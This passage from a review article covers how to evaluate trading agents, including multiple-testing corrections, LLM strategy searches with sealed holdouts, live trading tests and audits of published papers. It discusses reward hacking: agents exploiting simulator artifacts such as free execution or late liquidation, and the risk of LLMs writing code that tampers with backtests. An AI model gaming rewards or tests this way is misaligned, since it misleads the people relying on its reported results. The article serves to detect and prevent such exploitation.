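*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) gives a small example with a fixed rule instead of a learning agent. The rule was Gencay's own weekly trend-following system, applied to gold. Gencay rebuilt it in a research backtest and, before looking at any returns, confirmed that its entry and exit signals matched a reference version on every price bar. The research backtest included trading costs, while an earlier backtest on a commercial platform omitted them and used different gold prices and position sizes. The system underperformed holding gold in both backtests, so an error in the costs or position sizes of one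 is unlikely to explain the result. But both replayed recorded prices, so a flaw common to all replays could have gone unnoticed.

### Correcting for the number of attempts

Testing many strategies on the same data produces good results by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on one year of daily data. The standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio over 252 days is about $1/\sqrt{252}$, which is about 1 when annualized. The 100 measured annual ratios are therefore roughly draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest is about 2.5 on average.

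The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado derived in 2014, corrects for this. Its threshold approximates the best Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce in $N$ trials:

$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, $c\approx0.577$ is a constant, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. The deflated ratio is then

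$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right),$$

where $SR$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per observation (with $SR_0$ in the same units), $T$ is the number of observations, and $s$ and $k$ are the skewness and kurtosis of its returns. These last two adjust for lopsided returns and extreme days. The result lies between 0 and 1, and Gencay looks for at least 0.95.

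In the example, the threshold is an annual ratio of 2.53. If returns are normally distributed, a winner with a ratio of 2.5 has a deflated value of about 0.49. The same ratio from a single strategy chosen in advance would have a value of 0.99. After 100 trials, the winner needs an annual ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95.

The correction depends on an accurate count of the trials, which is ambiguous in reinforcement learning. One training run may update a policy thousands of times, and no obvious value of $N$ describes that search. A researcher can avoid the problem by scoring the finished agents on data that none of them trained on. $N$ is then the number of agents compared on those data, including those from abandoned settings and counting each random seed and saved version separately.

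A related measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, shows how often the winner on one half of the data falls into the lower half of the ranking on the other. The researcher cuts the returns of $H$ strategies into equal blocks of time, uses half of the blocks to pick the best strategy, and finds its rank $r$, counted from the bottom, on the remaining blocks. Then

$$\omega=\frac{r}{H+1},\qquad \lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega},$$

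and the probability of overfitting is the share of all possible splits in which $\lambda\le0$. Gencay uses 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits. If the winner among nine strategies comes third from the bottom on the other half, $\omega$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is −0.85, so this split counts towards overfitting. For independent strategies without skill, the probability is about 50% on average.

Neither measure protects against simulator artifacts. Gencay planted a strategy that had access to the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the period used for selection and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Gencay says the planted strategy also passes the test for the probability of overfitting, although the published probabilities come from a list of trials that excludes it. It would almost certainly pass, because a strategy that earns the same false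 profit in every block also keeps its rank.

### Rejecting crypto agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) used the probability of overfitting to decide which reinforcement learning agents to trust. The agents traded ten cryptocurrencies on five-minute data. The training period ran from February to April 2022, and the test period covered May and June, when the crypto market crashed twice.

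Gort and colleagues divided the training period into five parts. They trained each agent on three parts and validated it on the other two, for all ten possible combinations. They repeated this for 50 of the 2,700 possible settings of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate and network size. They chose 50 because, if any setting in the best 5% is good enough, that many random draws have a more than 90% chance of including one. They then calculated the probability of overfitting across the 50 sets of results and rejected an agent if that probability was 10% or more.

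Their main agent used PPO. For comparison, they trained PPO agents with two conventional ways of choosing settings, as well as agents based on two other algorithms, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic:

| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in test period |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| PPO, ten combinations of periods | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO, each of five periods validated in turn | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
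| PPO, one validation period | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| Soft Actor-Critic | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal holdings of the ten coins | – | – | −47.8% |

In Gort and colleagues' eight-week test of five agents, the main agent lost the least, but the other two accepted agents both lost more than the rejected PPO agent. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but one test of five agents neither establishes nor rules out that the overfitting test predicts returns. The probability of overfitting describes how often the winner's rank collapses and is not a p-value. The 10% threshold is therefore a convention and does not give the risk of wrongly rejecting a sound agent, although Gort and colleagues treat it that way.

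The test period was not fully held out either. The agents sold all their coins whenever an index of crypto volatility rose above 90.1, and Gort and colleagues set this threshold from the index's average level during the two crashes in the test period. Setting it this way gave the agents an advantage over the equal holdings. Gort and colleagues also ignored slippage in both training and testing, so their test could not expose an agent that profited from trading without slippage.

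### Automated searches for strategies

Three studies from 2026 let language models search for trading strategies instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. The model proposes a strategy, a fixed program backtests it, and the model may then propose another. Choosing the best of many backtests still favours strategies whose performance the backtest overstates, much as training does, so these studies also restrict what the model can submit.

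In Gencay's system, the model builds each strategy by calling approved tools, none of which offers future data, and cannot write code. The system records every backtest so that the deflated Sharpe ratio uses a complete count of trials. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks. The best one traded against recent price moves and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 from holding all the stocks equally. But luck alone would be expected to produce 1.21 after that many trials, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

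The probability of overfitting for this search was 1%, because the winner still ranked above most of the other candidates, many of which lost money. A low value shows that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show that the winner is profitable. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a strategy whose ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

*Hard to Fool* (Henry Zhang, 2026) describes a system that restricts the model further. In the current design, each proposal is a short data file that uses a fixed vocabulary to specify the entry time, the signal and the type of options position. The system rejects near-duplicates, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. A strategy must pass a discovery period and a validation period before the system tests it on a final holdout, which it can open only once. The system permanently records the opening before it reads the data, so even a run that crashes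 uses up the holdout.

In its thirteenth run, a language model proposed a strategy that reached this stage. The strategy sold options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 and had Sharpe ratios of 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation. On the holdout, the ratio was 0.26 and the average profit per trade fell by about 90%, so Zhang rejected it. The rejection was sensible, but the holdout covered only six months, too short a period to establish that the strategy was worthless. If the ratios are annual, the holdout ratio had a standard error of about 1.4, and a strategy with a true ratio of 2 would score 0.26 or less about one time in nine.

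*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows Python code but limits by date which data the code can read. A model may test at most five candidates on Chinese share data from 2022 and 2023. It then submits one strategy, which the platform runs on data from 2024. Nine models with different amounts of reasoning produced 38 such strategies.

| Study | What the model submits | Candidates | Survivors |
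|---|---|---|---|
| Gencay | Strategies built from approved tools | 100 from each of two models | None |
| Zhang | Data files in a fixed vocabulary (code in some earlier campaigns) | Varies, for example 40 in one search by a language model | None from the language model; two other findings |
| Qian and colleagues | Python code with dated data access | At most 5 in each of 38 runs | One beat the market in 2024 |

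The single success in the last row is weak evidence of skill. Its strategy returned 18.4%, compared with 17.1% for an equal holding of the whole market before costs, and one such result among 38 could easily be luck. Zhang's two findings also need care. The first is that a high share of off-exchange trading in a stock is associated with lower returns afterwards. The second is that the day's losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. Zhang found this while testing whether unusual price gaps continue, a hypothesis that failed. Zhang presents both as research findings rather than trading strategies.

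Qian and colleagues also compared models that received feedback on their candidate strategies with models that submitted a strategy without any. When they compared each model's best results in the two settings, the score for the research period was 10.4 points higher on average with feedback, but the score for 2024 was only 5.7 points higher. They infer that part of what the models learned was specific to 2022 and 2023. The comparison is rough, because the score for 2024 combines the same measures using a different, unpublished formula. The platform also publishes the 2024 results after each submission and accepts new submissions daily, so participants can gradually learn what works in the year that was meant to be held out.

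A restricted set of actions can stop a model from writing code that tampers with the test, but it does not correct a wrong price in the program that computes the profit. An approved input may also be flawed. In one of Zhang's campaigns, only one of 138 hypotheses formally passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

### How long a live test takes

Live trading removes the simulator but supplies data slowly. For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of $SR$, the expected t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) after $Y$ years is roughly

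$$t=SR\sqrt{Y}.$$

A strategy with a true ratio of 1 therefore needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, the usual standard for telling it from zero. Even then, bad luck would leave it below 2 about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing a two-sided test at the 5% level, the live test must last

$$Y=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{1}\right)^2\approx7.8\text{ years}.$$

Checking the account every minute instead of every day does little to shorten the time needed, because the uncertainty comes from the return over the whole period. Making many more independent bets can help by raising the Sharpe ratio. A high-frequency strategy with an annual ratio of 5 would need about four months.

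Jackson Wang measured similar uncertainty in practice. Across 26 backtests of language-model agents, most about a year long, the median width of the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9, as a standard error of 1 would predict. Pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A researcher can rerun a backtest with different seeds and average the results, but can't rerun a day of live trading.

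A live test can measure a simulator's errors much faster than it can measure skill. Suppose a researcher also sends every live order to the simulator and compares the two execution prices. Market movements affect both prices, so most of the noise cancels out. If the real price is worse by 0.08% on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.40%, about 100 independent orders are enough to put the average difference two standard errors from zero. An agent that trades several times a day could place that many orders in weeks, instead of the years it could take to measure skill.

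### Real losses as the training signal

A designer could also train without a simulator, which would leave no simulator artifacts to exploit. *OOM-RL* ("out-of-money reinforcement learning"; Liu and Chen, 2026) proposes using losses in live trading as the training signal. The reward is the portfolio's return after trading costs. If the account loses 20% of its starting capital, a large penalty applies and trading ends.

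In practice, no reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language models that write the trading code. When the account loses money, a human expert diagnoses the problem and instructs a model to change the code. Even the switch from daily to weekly trading, the most important change, was a manual decision the researchers made after discussions with a model.

Liu and Chen used their own money to trade Chinese shares from the CSI 300 index for 20 months. They report results as percentages and withhold the brokerage statements, so readers cannot check the returns or the size of the account.

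| Period | Trading days | Annualized return | CSI 300 | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July to October 2024, daily trading | 73 | 11.0% | 48.2% | 0.35 |
| October 2024 to September 2025, weekly trading | 235 | 13.6% | 19.2% | 0.91 |
| October 2025 to February 2026, weekly trading | 94 | 34.5% | 5.0% | 2.06 |
| Whole study | 402 | 18.0% | 21.2% | 0.96 |

The first version was highly profitable in simulation, with an annual turnover of 6,700%. In live trading, it lost an average of 0.08% to fees and slippage on each purchase or sale, which Liu and Chen say wiped out the simulated advantage. At that turnover, the costs come to 5.4% of the account a year, or 10.7% if the turnover figure counts each purchase and its matching sale as one trade. The account trailed the index by 37 percentage points a year in this period, so trading costs explain less than a third of the shortfall. Poor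 stock selection, or holding too little of a rapidly rising market, must account for much of the rest.

Liu and Chen had no parallel control and use the first period as the baseline, although the market and much of the system changed afterwards. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.35 to 2.06, but over such short periods the standard error of the difference is about 2.5, which is larger than the rise. Researchers who change a system after heavy losses will also often see better results even if the change did nothing, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

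Liu and Chen caution that the last period's return beyond market exposure is not statistically significant (p = 0.094) and does not establish lasting skill. They also report that a passive mix of cash, shares, bonds and gold gained 39.8% over the whole study, compared with 30.1% for the trading system, though they do not regard the mix as a matched benchmark. The clearest result is the measured trading cost, which a designer could put back into a simulator.

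### Two fleets in production

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger number of agents, all language models acting on users' instructions. In February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts traded real money for 21 days in 12 memecoins, crypto tokens that trade mainly on their popularity. The median account lost about half its money, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Fees were 2.3% per trade. From June to August, a later system ran several hundred agents that traded perpetual futures, mostly in paper accounts of \$10,000.

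The gap between backtest and live results cannot be measured from the record, because there was no matching backtest. Comparing the two fleets would not measure it either, since they traded different assets in different months, mostly with different models and rules.

Even the paper accounts used a simulator with artifacts. It filled orders at the current market price without slippage, charged no funding fees, and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange. These errors would normally raise the agents' reported returns, yet the second fleet lost \$217,000 between 8 June and 26 July at a standard fee, and would have lost \$148,000 without any fee. A loss in such a lenient simulator is fairly good evidence that the agents had no edge, whereas a profit would have been hard to interpret. But these agents had not been fitted to the simulator through training, so their losses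 do not show how much false profit an agent trained in it could have made.

The record also provides less evidence than the number of trades suggests. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent made their confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day share the same market moves. In one comparison, two agents with identical settings ran 15 minutes apart, and one lost \$88 while the other gained \$21. Barton and colleagues also retracted an apparent trading advantage from their earlier work after tracing it to a timestamp error.

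The second system's records include 5,035 real-money fills, on positions worth between \$14 and \$2,000. Barton and colleagues flag these fills but analyse them together with the paper accounts. Running the same orders through the paper simulator would directly measure its pricing errors, at least for small trades. This is worth doing soon, because the team plans to use the production record for reinforcement learning. If they calculate the reward with the current paper simulator, the next agents will learn to exploit free execution and late liquidation.

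## What published studies report about their safeguards

Readers can apply the earlier tests to a published result only if the researchers disclose how they trained and tested the agent. Four reviews from 2026 counted how often researchers do so. Most of the papers they cover are about agents built on large language models, not policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### How the reviewers chose and judged papers

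*Agentic Trading* is the largest of the four, covering 185 studies. Its counts are based on 80 of them, in which a system chose trades or portfolio weights and the researchers evaluated those choices in a closed loop, such as a backtest or a live market. The survey team found the first 19 of the 80 by searching several databases up to March 2026. The other 61 came from a later search of a single preprint server, and the team coded them only once. A recheck of 15 earlier records found no disagreements, but seven of those 15 are not among the 80.

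In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), Henry Zhang, who also built the strategy search with a single-use holdout, audited 91 papers from a curated collection of 233. Before coding any paper, Zhang registered the list of papers, a ten-field coding scheme, the analysis program and five hypotheses, which made it harder to adjust the rules to the results. Language models coded the papers and had to support each entry with a quotation. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the paper.

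A second language model recoded 18 randomly chosen papers without access to the first model's results. The two sets of codes matched on trading costs in all 18 papers and on the other reported fields in 89% to 94%. Perfect agreement on 18 papers could occur even if the true disagreement rate were about 15%, and two language models may make the same mistakes. Zhang sells research tools in this field but has released the codes and quotations for others to check. Zhang also logged three corrections, one of them to an analysis program whose selection of papers guaranteed a 100% result for one hypothesis.

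In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) graded 30 studies on whether a reader could fully reconstruct each assumption, partly reconstruct it or not find it at all. One graded the studies and the other reviewed the grades. According to Zhang, a later version, *Execution realism and reproducibility in LLM-based trading systems*, withholds the counts until its authors have validated them. The first version's figures are therefore provisional.

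Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, judged 18 papers on six criteria. They chose the papers to represent different designs. A paper met a criterion in full only if all its relevant experiments did. None of the four reviews used a random sample, so their percentages describe only the papers they examined.

### Costs and order execution

All four reviews counted how many papers report trading costs, but they used different rules:

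| Review | Papers judged | What counted | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| *Agentic Trading* | 80 | An explicit cost model | 47 (59%) |
| Zhang | 75 with a trading test | Costs deducted in the main experiment | 37 (49%); 7 of these modelled costs from data |
| Yao and Zheng | 30 | Any usable information on costs or turnover | 14 (47%), none complete |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 | Commission and at least one other cost, with amounts | None in full, 7 in part |

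About half of the papers disclose something about costs, but few disclose enough for a reader to recalculate the profit. Of the 37 papers in Zhang's count, 30 used a flat rate, typically 0.05% to 0.20% or a fixed commission. A flat rate cannot reflect the higher cost of trading in large sizes or in volatile markets, where an agent may learn to trade most.

The survey's pooled figures also hide a large difference between its two batches:

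| Reported in *Agentic Trading* | First 19 studies | Later 61 studies | All 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time-ordered data splits | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Transaction costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Survivorship controls | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| Execution rules | 11 | 36 | 47 |

The survey team cautions against reading this apparently large improvement as a trend, because both the search and the depth of coding changed between batches. The pooled 59% for costs depends heavily on how many studies each batch contributed.

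Yao and Zheng judged cost reporting in seven papers that Xu and colleagues also judged, and the two teams disagreed on two of them. One of the two is about a cryptocurrency agent called CryptoTrade. Xu and colleagues mention a proportional fee for it, while Yao and Zheng recorded no usable information on costs. The teams may have read different versions of the paper.

Yao and Zheng found some information on the timing of orders in 26 of their 30 studies, but graded the description as full in only seven. The rest often omit whether an order trades at the same closing price that produced the signal or at a later one. Without this detail, a reader cannot rule out the timing errors described in the section on backtests.

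### Timing, asset selection and search

An agent can still have access to future information when its data are split in time order. Xu and colleagues checked whether papers described when each type of input became available and the steps from signal to trade. Each of the 14 papers they judged on timing gave only part of this description.

They were similarly strict about survivorship bias. None of the 14 papers they judged on asset selection reconstructed which assets a trader could have chosen at the time or explained how the backtest treated assets that later disappeared. FinCon, a team of language-model agents, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods. Its choice of companies therefore depended partly on news from the test period, though nobody has estimated how much this affected its returns.

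Language models can also memorise the test period during training. Zhang found that 21 of the 75 papers (28%) controlled for this by testing after the model's training cutoff, trading live or using a model trained only on text available at the time. This figure summarises the whole sample better than the more alarming one Zhang emphasises, which is that 98% of the 51 papers whose test period is not known to follow the cutoff had no such control. That group excludes, by definition, the papers that used the most common control, testing after a known cutoff.

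Thirty of the 75 papers (40%) reported a number of trials or a result corrected for multiple trials, far more than the 10% Zhang had predicted. But in 13 of the 23 papers that gave only a number, it was the number of times one configuration was run with different random seeds. Repeated runs show how much the results vary, not how many strategies the researchers tried. That leaves 17 papers (23%) that disclosed the size of their search or corrected for it.

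In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times gives 60 results. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average chooses among 12 options, while one who picks the best single run chooses among 60. Readers can't work out either number from a paper that mentions only "five runs". Xu and colleagues also found direct selection on test data in FinMem. The FinMem team repeated its trials five times and ran a significance test, but chose the agent's attitude to risk by the highest return in the test period.

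The median test period in Zhang's audit was only 12 months, and an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 12 months of data has a standard error of about 1. Only five of the 75 papers deducted costs, controlled for the model's memory and reported the number of trials.

### Reward hacking in the survey

The survey *Agentic Trading* warns that agents can game reward proxies "through simulator artifacts". If researchers claim that an agent improves by learning, the survey asks them to report which rewards they optimised, over what horizon and with what safeguards against reward hacking.

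The survey cites no measured case for this warning or for its later remark about backtester artifacts. Elsewhere it cites a study of the gap between backtests and live trading in crypto markets, but such a gap can have many causes besides reward hacking.

The survey's main text and summary tables do not give the number of studies that report safeguards against reward hacking, or the number of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Its seven recommended practices cover data, time splits, actions, execution costs, leakage, published code and tests of multi-agent systems, but not safeguards against reward hacking. A researcher could follow all seven without explaining the reward in the paper, although published code would probably reveal it.

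The survey team also observes that few researchers report failures, such as abandoned reward schemes or agents that did worse in live trading. Wen-Ting Wang is an exception, and describes giving up on four settings after tracing the gains to artifacts. If most researchers drop such projects without publishing them, reviews of published papers will miss some of the best evidence of exploitation.

### What the counts can and cannot show

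These counts show whether a reader could detect exploitation, but not whether it happened. If a paper doesn't state its cost assumptions, readers cannot tell whether trading was free in the simulator. The researchers may have included realistic costs and forgotten to report them, or the agent may have traded so rarely that costs hardly mattered.

Full disclosure does not rule out exploitation either. Gort and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they ignored slippage, but readers cannot tell whether their agents profited from its absence. A paired test could show this, but none of the four reviews counted how many papers include one.

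Zhang came closest to testing whether papers with weaker safeguards report higher profits. Only 13 papers stated a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion. The median was 1.62 for the 11 that modelled costs and 3.46 for the two that did not. Zhang does not treat this difference as evidence, since two papers are far too few. Even a large sample could not show that omitting costs caused the higher ratios, because the papers would cover different strategies in different markets.

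The rates apply only partly to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Yao and Zheng excluded such agents unless they also used a language model. Xu and colleagues' sample includes FLAG-Trader, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning. They found no disclosure of its trading costs, its choice of assets or what the model might have memorized about the test period, but this is a single paper.

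Test dates, costs and asset selection matter for both kinds of agent. A training cutoff matters little for a small network trained from scratch on market data. Omitting a cost may do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the agent can learn to trade more often. The reviews do not separately count the disclosures that matter most here, such as the reward formula, fill model and simulated market impact.

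### A minimum report for a trading agent

Zhang proposes six lines that would let a reader judge a trading result in a minute. They cover the test period and number of assets, the language model and its cutoff, the costs, the size of the search, a statistic corrected for that search, and a benchmark. The other reviews add questions about the reward, the simulator and the variation between runs. Together they suggest a short report suited to trained agents:

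| Item | What the researchers should state |
|---|---|
| Reward | The formula that training maximises, its time horizon and any safeguards against reward hacking |
| Simulator | The timing of orders, the fill model and how prices respond to the agent |
| Costs | Every cost charged, and the cost at which the profit disappears |
| Information | When each input became available and, for a language model, its version and training cutoff |
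| Assets and dates | The test period, the assets, and how and when the researchers chose them |
| Search | The number of configurations tried, the runs of each, the rule for choosing the winner and a corrected statistic such as the deflated Sharpe ratio |
| Result | Profit after costs in every run, beside a benchmark with similar market exposure |
| Paired test | The trained policy's score before and after correcting the most doubtful assumption |

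The reviewers' lists do not include a paired test, but Xu and colleagues note that attributing a result to one assumption requires a matched comparison. A paired test is also the only item in the table that directly measures exploitation.

Readers would still need code and trade records to verify these statements. *Agentic Trading* surveyed 80 studies and found public code for 35. It rated only two of those as runnable, and neither included everything needed to reproduce the results.

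The break-even cost in the third row is easy to calculate. If a strategy earns $g$ a year more than its benchmark before costs and trades $u$ times the value of the account, the advantage disappears at a cost of

$$c^*=\frac{g}{u}$$

per unit of money traded. With an advantage of 10% and turnover of 50 times the account, the break-even cost is 0.20%. At the 0.08% that Liu and Chen measured in live trading, the strategy would keep an advantage of 6%. At 0.25%, it would trail its benchmark by 2.5%.

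This calculation assumes that the trades stay the same. Xu and colleagues recommend first recalculating the profit on a fixed record of trades, then rerunning the policy in conditions that would change its later decisions. A reinforcement learning agent may also need retraining, since it would probably trade less if it were trained with higher costs.

A high break-even cost can also be misleading, because a strategy can have one even when all its profit comes from look-ahead. For example, the agent that traded at past prices in the random 1% market gained 1% a day from one purchase and one sale, so its break-even cost was 0.5% per trade, far above the usual cost of trading large stocks.
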